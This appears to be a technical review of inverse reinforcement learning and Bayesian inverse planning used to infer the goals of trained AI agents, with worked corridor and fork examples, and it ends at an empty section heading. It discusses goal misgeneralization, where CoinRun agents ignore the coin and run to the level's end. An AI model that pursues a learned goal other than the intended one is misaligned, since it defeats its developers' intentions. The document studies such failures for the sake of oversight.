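# Inferring the Goals of Trained AI Agents with Bayesian Inverse Planning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

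## What it means to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and IRL models the agent as seeking a high total. Inverse planning, a method from cognitive science, infers which goal would lead a planner to act as the agent did, usually with Bayes' rule. Researchers developed both approaches largely to study and imitate people, and later applied them to artificial agents, including game-playing networks, simulated robots and, most recently, language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

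The simple platform game CoinRun illustrates the problem. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have never met, and only collecting the coin earns reward. Suppose an agent has trained on thousands of levels and now reaches the coin almost every time. An observer who has only recordings of its play cannot tell whether it seeks the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because both goals lead to the same run to the right. More recordings of the same kind won't help, so the observer has to move the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the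 end of the level.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most work in this field describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in; in CoinRun, a state includes the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. The actions are the moves the agent can make. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect this probability once the current ones are known. The reward function gives the reward for each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

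A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occur. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total reward from that state on, which is the sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … averaged over whatever is random. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same total for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest achievable Q.

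For example, an agent stands in the middle cell of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. The coin lies in the right-hand cell, collecting it pays 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. An agent that steps right can collect the coin on its second step, so the optimal Q for "right" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it steps left first, it can collect the coin on its fourth step at the earliest, so the optimal Q for "left" is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Both values stay the same under a reward that pays 10 for reaching the right-hand cell, with or without the coin. They differ between the two reward functions only if the coin is moved, for instance to the left-hand cell. The coin reward then gives 9 for stepping left and 7.29 for stepping right, while the end-of-corridor reward still gives 7.29 for left and 9 for right.

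In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. IRL works backwards from behaviour to rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or a set of its trajectories, given the MDP without its reward function. The field calls the observed agent the "expert", however well or badly it performs.

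The CoinRun case also requires a distinction between two things that everyday speech would call the "goal". The training reward is the reward function the developers used, which gave 10 for the coin in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. The learned goal is the reward function that best describes what the trained agent pursues. The two can differ because the training reward shapes the network only through the adjustments it causes during training. After that, a CoinRun network receives pixels and produces moves, and the reward function plays no further part. If "go right" earned just as much during training as "get the coin", the rewards did not favour either one. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A learned goal in this sense is a description of behaviour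 and does not imply that the network stores a representation of that goal in its weights.

### Origins in the study of people

Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. By Arora and Doshi's account, Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose reward functions are hard to specify by hand. Russell also pointed out that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the preferences behind it still apply.

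In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem mathematically and described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and it always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To narrow it down, they used a heuristic that prefers reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. They proposed using the method for acquiring skills from a demonstrator and for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system".

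Much of the later work followed the first of these uses. Arora and Doshi's best-known example is a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward function over 24 features, which researchers had inferred from an expert pilot. That work succeeds if the helicopter flies well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that understanding the demonstrator requires a stricter standard. An inferred reward can help an imitator perform well even if it misrepresents what the pilot wanted, so inferring a trained agent's goal requires the stricter standard.

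Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, reached the same inversion from psychology by studying how people infer goals from the actions they watch. Sixteen participants saw animations of a small circle, described as a member of an intelligent alien species, moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The competing computer models solved the maze as an MDP for each possible goal and assumed that the circle was Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q) and so rarely made serious mistakes. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action, and at β = 0 it chooses at random.

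Some of the mazes had a gap in the central wall. When the circle went around the wall despite the gap, people rated goal B as less likely, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same detour gave them no such reason to doubt B. Across 99 such stimuli, a model that allowed the circle to change its goal midway had a correlation of 0.97 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. But a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards, reached 0.96, and only a small group of trials distinguished it from the best model.

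The fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model at β = 2.0, which assumes less noise. With one goal available, the fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, whereas the changing-goal model could treat the same paths as fairly deliberate. How noisy an agent looks therefore depends on which goals the observer considers. The experiment doesn't test whether the inferred goals are true, because the experimenters drew the circles' paths themselves and the correlations measure agreement with human judges.

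Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied the idea to artificial systems and added a preliminary question, whether a goal describes the system better than a plain input-output rule. A falling stone's motion is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a supposed wish to reach the ground. For the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program, "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of weights.

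### What changes when the agent is a trained network

When a network has been trained by reinforcement learning, an observer can at least compare an inferred reward with the written training reward, whereas a psychologist cannot look up a participant's reward function. The observer can also run the network repeatedly from the same starting point, and neither fatigue nor memory of earlier runs affects its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues ran a language model 3,000 times in their baseline test on grid mazes, with ten runs on each of ten random grids for every combination of five grid sizes and six wall densities.

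Being free to choose the environments matters more than the number of runs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. The first is only a matter of units, since doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, changes no decision in any environment. The second arises when the agent never has to choose between two candidate goals in a particular environment, as in CoinRun with the coin at the end. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can impose any transition dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can completely remove the second kind of ambiguity in a small (logarithmic) number of experiments. Their examples are a driver on different terrains and a mouse in different mazes, but a simulated agent is much easier to study this way. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally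 in every environment, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

Trained networks also offer a closer view of the policy. An observer must estimate a person's choice probabilities from many choices, but a policy network typically computes a probability for every action, which the observer can read off. Language models that reason before they act complicate this. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen action converges to 1 once the model has written out its reasoning, so they counted actions over repeated runs instead. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and forced a choice. The probability of the action that the model would eventually take averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final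 quarter, so the action probability for such models depends on when the observer measures it.

Researchers can also train one agent to reach the coin and another to reach the end of the level, then compare how they behave. Langosco and colleagues note that, in principle, training agents on every candidate reward and recording how often they produce the observed trajectory would supply the link between goals and actions that IRL needs. They call this calculation intractable in practice. Training a few reference agents with known rewards is feasible, though, and lets researchers test an inference method before relying on it.

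Despite these advantages, trained agents' mistakes may follow different patterns from human mistakes, many of which psychologists have catalogued. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations, some from people and some from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method variant that worked best on the artificial demonstrations was not the one that worked best on the human ones, and they concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data. Their study concerns imitation, and its human data covered just two tasks with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about applying assumptions about one kind of demonstrator to the other.

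Language models sometimes behave more strangely. Okcu and colleagues describe three occasions when a model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who saw a person walk into a wall would conclude that the person had not noticed it. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their mazes, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of all the model's moves were optimal, but 75% of the others went towards the key. The key may have distracted the model, or having the key may have been a small part of its goal.

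### Two questions and an imperfect answer key

Choosing between those readings requires a rationality model, which is an assumption about how likely each action is, given a goal. In the corridor, the agent might take one step right when the coin is in the left-hand cell. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, that step is about 5.5 times as likely under the end-of-corridor reward as under the coin reward, which is moderate evidence. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. Throughout, this report considers how much the inferred goal depends on the assumed rationality model and how often these methods recover a known objective.

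The training reward is a flawed standard for checking an inferred goal. Comparing the reward numbers directly doesn't work because, as Amin and Singh point out, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units. Arora and Doshi recommend taking the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and measuring how much value it gains or loses, under the true reward, compared with the expert's own policy. This solves the units problem but still assumes that the expert pursues the true reward. That assumption fails in CoinRun, where a method that inferred the goal "reach the end of the level" from the agent running past the coin would score badly against the training reward, even though it would be right about the agent.

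Weak ability also makes an agent's goal harder to infer. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps failing to reach its target may have the goal but lack the skill. A half-trained network may not pursue anything consistently enough for any reward function to describe it well. So when an inferred reward disagrees with the training reward, the method may have erred, the agent may have learned something else, or it may have learned very little. Researchers can distinguish these cases by using the inferred reward to predict what the agent will do in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, and then running the agent there.

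## How a posterior over goals is computed from actions

Inverse planning produces a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the observed behaviour. To compute it, the observer first chooses a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions to consider, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability before observing any behaviour. The space can be a short list, such as the four goals Orseau and colleagues used, one for each coloured balloon in a grid world, with equal prior probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward of each state be any number between two limits, so a world with N states has an N-dimensional space of reward functions. They suggested a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing more. They preferred a prior that peaks at zero when most states probably have negligible reward,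 and one that peaks at the low and high ends when a few goal states probably stand out. In large worlds, researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features and infer only the weights.

Next, the observer solves the planning problem for each candidate reward. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E averages over random transitions:

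Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ]

A standard algorithm called value iteration starts from arbitrary values and applies this equation until they stop changing.

A rationality model then turns the action values into action probabilities. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions to get the likelihood of the behaviour under that reward, multiplies by the prior, and divides by the total over all candidates so that the results add up to 1:

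P(R | data) = P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … ÷ (the same product summed over every candidate)

The transition probabilities don't appear because they are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying the action probabilities step by step is valid only if each action depends on the current state alone, which is why Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that doesn't change over time. A trained network with frozen weights and no memory meets this condition, but a language model that can reread its earlier moves meets it only if the state includes those moves.

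### Four rationality models

Most of this literature uses one of four models. In the table, n is the number of available actions and n* is the number that tie for best.

| Model | Probability of action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1/n* if a is a best action, otherwise 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | (1 − ε)/n* if a is a best action, otherwise ε/(n − n*) |
| Boltzmann-rational | exp(β Q*(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)) |
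| Maximum causal entropy | exp(Qsoft(s, a)/α) ÷ Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a′)/α) |

Under the optimal model, a single mistake permanently rules out a goal. Under the epsilon-greedy model, the agent makes mistakes at a fixed rate ε regardless of how bad they are, so walking off a cliff is as likely as taking a slightly longer path. (The table gives Orseau and colleagues' version. In the usual definition, the random choice can also be a best action.) Reinforcement learning algorithms often use epsilon-greedy exploration during training. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude such exploration from their Boltzmann-rational model, so an observer who uses that model should record the agent with exploration switched off.

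The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy formulas look almost identical, with 1/α in the place of β, but they use different action values. Ordinary Q-values assume perfect play from the next step onwards. Soft Q-values replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version:

Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γα × log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α) ]

This recursion describes an agent that maximises its reward plus α times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one turns the procedure into value iteration. A Boltzmann-rational agent uses the values from value iteration, so it rates each action as though it will make no mistakes later, even though it will make some. A maximum causal entropy agent allows for its own later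 randomness and also values having several good options. Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of allowing for later randomness with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who might miss a connection has reason to take the direct train, and soft Q-values roughly capture that reasoning.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the second effect with three equally good paths from A to B. At the first junction, one road is path 3, and the other leads to a second junction where paths 1 and 2 divide. With ordinary Q-values, both roads at the first junction are worth the same, so the agent takes path 3 half the time and each of the other paths a quarter of the time. With soft Q-values and α = 1, the road that leads to two paths is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more, so the agent takes it two-thirds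 of the time, and each path has a probability of one third.

An observer inferring a goal reasons in the opposite direction, from actions to rewards. If the agent takes the road to the second junction two times in three, an observer using soft Q-values can explain this with equal rewards. But a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 requires that road to be worth 0.69 more, which looks like a preference. The two models agree only when no further decisions follow.

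### A worked example at a fork

At a fork, an agent goes right four times and left once. The observer considers three goals with equal priors. Going right is worth 1 more than going left under "wants right", 1 less under "wants left", and the same under "indifferent". Nothing happens after the fork, so the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models give the same action probabilities.

With β = 1, an agent takes the direction it prefers with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269. With β = 4, these probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. The equal priors cancel, so each posterior is the likelihood divided by the sum of its column. The sums are 0.1119 for β = 1 and 0.0480 for β = 4.

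| Goal | Likelihood, β = 1 | Posterior | Likelihood, β = 4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants right | 0.731⁴ × 0.269 = 0.0768 | 0.69 | 0.982⁴ × 0.018 = 0.0167 | 0.35 |
| Wants left | 0.269⁴ × 0.731 = 0.0038 | 0.03 | 0.018⁴ × 0.982 = 0.0000001 | under 0.001 |
| Indifferent | 0.5⁵ = 0.0313 | 0.28 | 0.5⁵ = 0.0313 | 0.65 |

The leading goal depends on β because of the single step to the left. At β = 4, an agent that wants to go right almost never goes left, so that step favours "indifferent" by a factor of about 28, while the four steps to the right favour "wants right" by a factor of only 15. The leading goal switches from "wants right" to "indifferent" at a β of about 3.3. More data with the same ratio of right to left steps widens the disagreement between the two values of β. After 40 steps right and 10 left, β = 1 gives odds of about 8,000 to 1 for "wants right" over "indifferent",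 while β = 4 gives odds of about 500 to 1 for "indifferent".

An observer who doesn't know β can put a prior on it as well. Suppose that β = 1 and β = 4 are equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of each goal is then the average of its two entries in the table:

- Wants right: (0.0768 + 0.0167)/2 = 0.0468, for a posterior of 0.59
- Wants left: (0.0038 + 0.0000001)/2 = 0.0019, for a posterior of 0.02
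- Indifferent: 0.0313 either way, for a posterior of 0.39

The same calculation raises the probability of β = 1 from 0.5 to 0.70, because the mixed behaviour fits a noisier agent better. After 50 steps with the same mix of actions, the odds for "wants right" over "indifferent" reach about 4,000 to 1. The combination of "wants right" and β = 4 is by then too improbable to matter. Putting a prior on β makes it possible to infer β from the data instead of fixing it in advance, although this example allows only two values. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that their probabilities should also depend on this parameter, but they keep it fixed for simplicity.

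Another option is to fit β to the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) describes a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting β is log 2 ≈ 0.69. For the fork, which has the same 4-to-1 odds but a value gap of 1 instead of 2, the best-fitting β is log 4 ≈ 1.39. Fitting β also removes the dependence on the arbitrary scale of the utility function. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utility function makes a mouse that always finds the cheese look more strongly driven by it, although its preferences are the same.

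Whichever method the observer chooses, the range of ε it allows affects the result. Orseau and colleagues average the epsilon-greedy model over all values of ε from 0 to 1, which has an exact solution. When there are only two actions and one is best at every step, the likelihood is 1/(T + 1) divided by the number of ways to arrange the correct choices among T steps. At the fork, this is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30 for both "wants right" and "wants left", because an agent that wants to go left and errs 80% of the time behaves like one that wants to go right and errs 20% of the time. Limiting ε to at most one half excludes agents that do worse than chance and gives posteriors of 0.61, 0.07 and 0.32. Using the full range is less of a problem in Orseau and colleagues' grid world, where the agent has four actions and errors are spread over three of them. There, a sequence of five actions that matches a goal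 on four steps is 27 times as likely under that goal as a sequence that matches it on one.

### Bayesian IRL

With three candidates, normalising means adding three numbers. With a continuous space of rewards, the sum becomes an integral that has no exact solution except in special cases. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and its optimal policy, and then repeats three steps:

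1. It picks a neighbouring reward function at random.
2. It checks whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward and, if not, repairs the policy with a little more planning.
3. It moves to the new reward function with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.

The algorithm uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it never needs the normalising constant. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to converge grows roughly as N². The proof requires rewards no larger than about 1/N. They argue that this is no real restriction, because scaling all rewards down by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At a fixed β, however, such small rewards describe an agent that acts almost at random when N is large, so the guarantee does not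 cover agents that reliably choose good actions in large worlds.

The method returns sampled reward functions, which the user can summarise in several ways. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward is also the best policy for someone who has to act under this uncertainty. The single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is a poorer summary when the posterior has several peaks. The mean can also mislead when the aim is to infer an agent's goal. At the fork with β = 1, the mean value gap is 0.69 − 0.03 ≈ 0.65, which matches none of the three candidates. The full set of samples would show that "wants right" and "indifferent" are both plausible.

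This work has included artificial agents from the start. Ramachandran and Amir give a policy learned by reinforcement learning as an example of what their model covers. They tested the model on agents trained in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped the training before the agents became optimal. Their posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm.

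### Maximum entropy IRL

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues instead required a model of the agent to reproduce its average behaviour. They described each path by its feature totals, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and wrote the reward as a weighted sum of these totals. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. In a world without random transitions, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(reward of the path).

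The algorithm finds the weights by gradient ascent. It computes how often the current model visits each state and compares the model's average features with those in the demonstrations. Then it raises the weight of every feature that the agent collects more often than the model does, lowers the others, and repeats until the averages match. At the fork, with "went right" as the only feature, the weight w must satisfy e^w/(e^w + 1) = 0.8, so w = log 4 ≈ 1.39. This equals the best-fitting β, because only the product of β and the value gap affects the probabilities. The method returns one set of weights, so it would return 1.39 whether the agent went right on 4 steps out of 5 or 4,000 out of 5,000, whereas a posterior would be much narrower in the second case.

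Once the features match, the model gets as much reward as the agent does under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features, whether or not the weights are the agent's own. In their main application, Ziebart and colleagues learned the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, their model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for a model with Boltzmann-rational choices at each junction. This small difference was measured on human drivers, not AI agents.

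The 2008 model handles random transitions by multiplying exp(reward) by the probability of the outcome. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this makes the modelled agent seek risks. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 0, while a shortcut gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise. The lucky outcome alone has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, against 1 for the safe route, so the model predicts the agent will take the shortcut 94% of the time. An observer using this model would therefore take an agent's sensible choice of the safe route as evidence that it did not want the outcome worth 5.

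The maximum causal entropy model of 2010 corrects this by measuring only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes each one. The soft Q-value of the shortcut is then its average reward, −89.5, so the modelled agent almost never takes it.

Gleave and Toyer also show that matching features in this model is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. A neural network can then replace the weighted sum, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the demonstrations more probable. The original feature-matching argument no longer applies to such a reward, but Gleave and Toyer report that the approach still seems to work well in practice.

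### Adversarial IRL

Even with a neural reward, the planning algorithm has to find the best soft policy again after every change to the reward. Exact planning is infeasible for a simulated robot with continuous movements and unknown physics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) instead trains a policy alongside the reward. A discriminator network learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's steps, and the policy network learns to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

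An ordinary discriminator would be no use as a reward. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the best it can do is to output 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues therefore gave theirs a particular form, in which f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for the action:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

In each round, the algorithm runs the policy, trains the discriminator on the expert's steps and the policy's, and then improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term rewards the policy for being random, so the policy learns to maximize f plus its entropy, as in the maximum causal entropy model. When training ends with D at 0.5 everywhere, the policy matches the expert's and exp(f) equals π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. At the fork, with an expert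 that goes right 80% of the time, f is −0.22 for right and −1.61 for left, a difference of 1.39, as before.

In this form, f amounts to a bonus for doing what the expert would do, and it may reward the wrong actions once the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward estimate, which depends only on the state, and h is a separate term that reflects how promising each state is. If transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a further technical condition, then g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The method returns a single reward estimate and a policy that imitates the expert, but no posterior.

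The reinforcement learning algorithm inside the loop adds its own rationality assumption. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward, with proximal policy optimisation, which in their analysis maximises reward alone. They proved that, for an expert that is optimal in the ordinary sense, soft actor-critic leaves an extra term in the recovered reward that depends on the expert's policy and the environment. Soft actor-critic imitated the expert better, but they recommend proximal policy optimisation for recovering the reward. Two teams that run "adversarial IRL" on the same agent can therefore infer different goals because they chose different reinforcement learning algorithms.

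### Bayesian methods for neural networks

When Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022, researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments. Some later work makes the problem easier by not computing the full posterior. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, computes only the MAP estimate for a weighted sum of features. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes another simplification, which is to treat the reward as a Gaussian process, so that similar states tend to have similar rewards. According to the review, researchers still use approximations such as Markov chain sampling in more complex cases.

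A more powerful shortcut is to reason about Q-values first. Finding the Q-values for a given reward takes a whole planning computation, but going the other way takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them. In the five-cell corridor with the coin at the right-hand end, for example, stepping right from the middle is worth 9 and the best action in the next cell is worth 10, so the reward for the step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is correct. Each sampling step takes little enough computation that the algorithm can also compute gradients, which guide the random walk towards probable regions. ValueWalk was the first Markov chain method for Bayesian IRL in continuous state spaces, but it still scales poorly to large numbers of dimensions.

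Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. AVRIL, a method from 2021, approximated the posterior over rewards this way but kept only a single estimate of each Q-value. In QVIRL, the 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, a neural network outputs a mean and a spread for every Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. QVIRL also uses two standard approximations, one because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, and the other because the average Boltzmann probability over uncertain Q-values has no exact formula.

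Bajgar and colleagues tested the resulting posteriors on 100 random 8 × 8 grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should contain the true reward for 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals did so for 90.1% of states and ValueWalk's for 88.8%, but AVRIL's did so for only 52.1%, so a user of AVRIL would have been far too confident about the agent's goal. The simulated experts were themselves Boltzmann-rational, with β = 2, so the test shows how well each method approximates the posterior, but not whether the intervals would be well calibrated for a network whose mistakes follow some other pattern.

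QVIRL also learned from raw screen images of two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. The expert was an agent trained by reinforcement learning that chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule. After 20 demonstrations, the policy derived from the posterior scored 19.7 at Pong, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method, and QVIRL gave the expert's held-out actions a much higher probability than IQ-Learn did. Neither result establishes that the inferred reward matches the game's score. Bajgar and colleagues caution that QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data, and they recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations, such as those the imitating policy visits.

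## Theory: what complete knowledge of a policy reveals about its reward

A reward function is partially identifiable when several reward functions explain the same policy equally well. To isolate this problem, suppose that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities in every state and has the right rationality model, including its β or α. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows by counting that even this observer cannot work out the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined.

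The free numbers are the values of the states. For a maximum causal entropy agent with policy π, Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can choose any function v of the state, and exactly one reward will then produce π with v as its value function:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

The policy shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

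### Two changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for each transition to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a corridor with the states s0, s1 and goal, an agent can step left or right. Stepping left at s0 leaves it there. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. We then add a potential of 5 at s1 and 0 elsewhere.

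| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| s1 to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| s0 to s0 (stepping left) | 0 | 0 |

The return for walking from s0 to the goal is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the altered one. Stepping to s1 and back returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, so the agent gains nothing by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly. At s1, the optimal Q-values fall from 1 to −4 for "right" and from 0.81 to −4.19 for "left". Both drop by 5, so the gap between them is still 0.19, and a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action as often as before. Yet someone who read the altered reward as a description of the agent's goals would conclude that it wants to reach s1 and dislikes the goal.

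More data from this corridor cannot distinguish the two rewards, because they give every possible trajectory the same likelihood. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore always equals the ratio of their priors. A prior that peaks at zero, like one of those Ramachandran and Amir suggested, would favour the original reward only because its numbers are smaller.

The other change is next-state redistribution, which matters when the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose a lever opens room A or room B with equal probability. An agent that gets 1 for either room behaves just like one that gets −10 for room A and 12 for room B, since both expect 1 from pulling the lever. Redistribution covers any change that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state, including arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen.

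### What each rationality model recovers

Skalse and Abate proved that, under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy model, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. They also proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by these changes and multiplication by a positive constant. An observer with the right model can therefore recover the complete ranking of policies, including those the agent never follows, for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the observer saw the agent. If β is unknown, the observer also can't recover the scale of the reward, but the ranking doesn't depend on it.

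The optimality model recovers much less. In the corridor, an optimal agent always steps right. A reward that gives 0 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left produces the same behaviour, although it does not depend on the goal. The Boltzmann-rational model distinguishes the two rewards by the agent's mistakes. Under the goal reward, stepping left is worse than stepping right by 0.09 at s0 and 0.19 at s1, so the agent should err more often at s0. Under the other reward, the gap is 1 in both states. Rescaling the rewards cannot make the two error patterns match, because the gap differs between states only under the goal reward.

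Two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by what Skalse and Abate call an optimality-preserving transformation. Such a transformation gives each state any new value, then sets the rewards so that the actions that were already optimal achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. In every environment except those with one state and two actions, some rewards share their optimal policies but rank other policies differently. An observer can recover even the set of optimal policies only if the agent uses every action that ties for best. If the agent always takes one of two equally good paths, the observer cannot tell whether the paths are equally good or the chosen one is better.

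The extra information under the noisy models thus comes entirely from how often the agent makes each mistake. A well-trained agent makes few mistakes, and their frequencies reveal its preferences only if the rationality model describes them correctly.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

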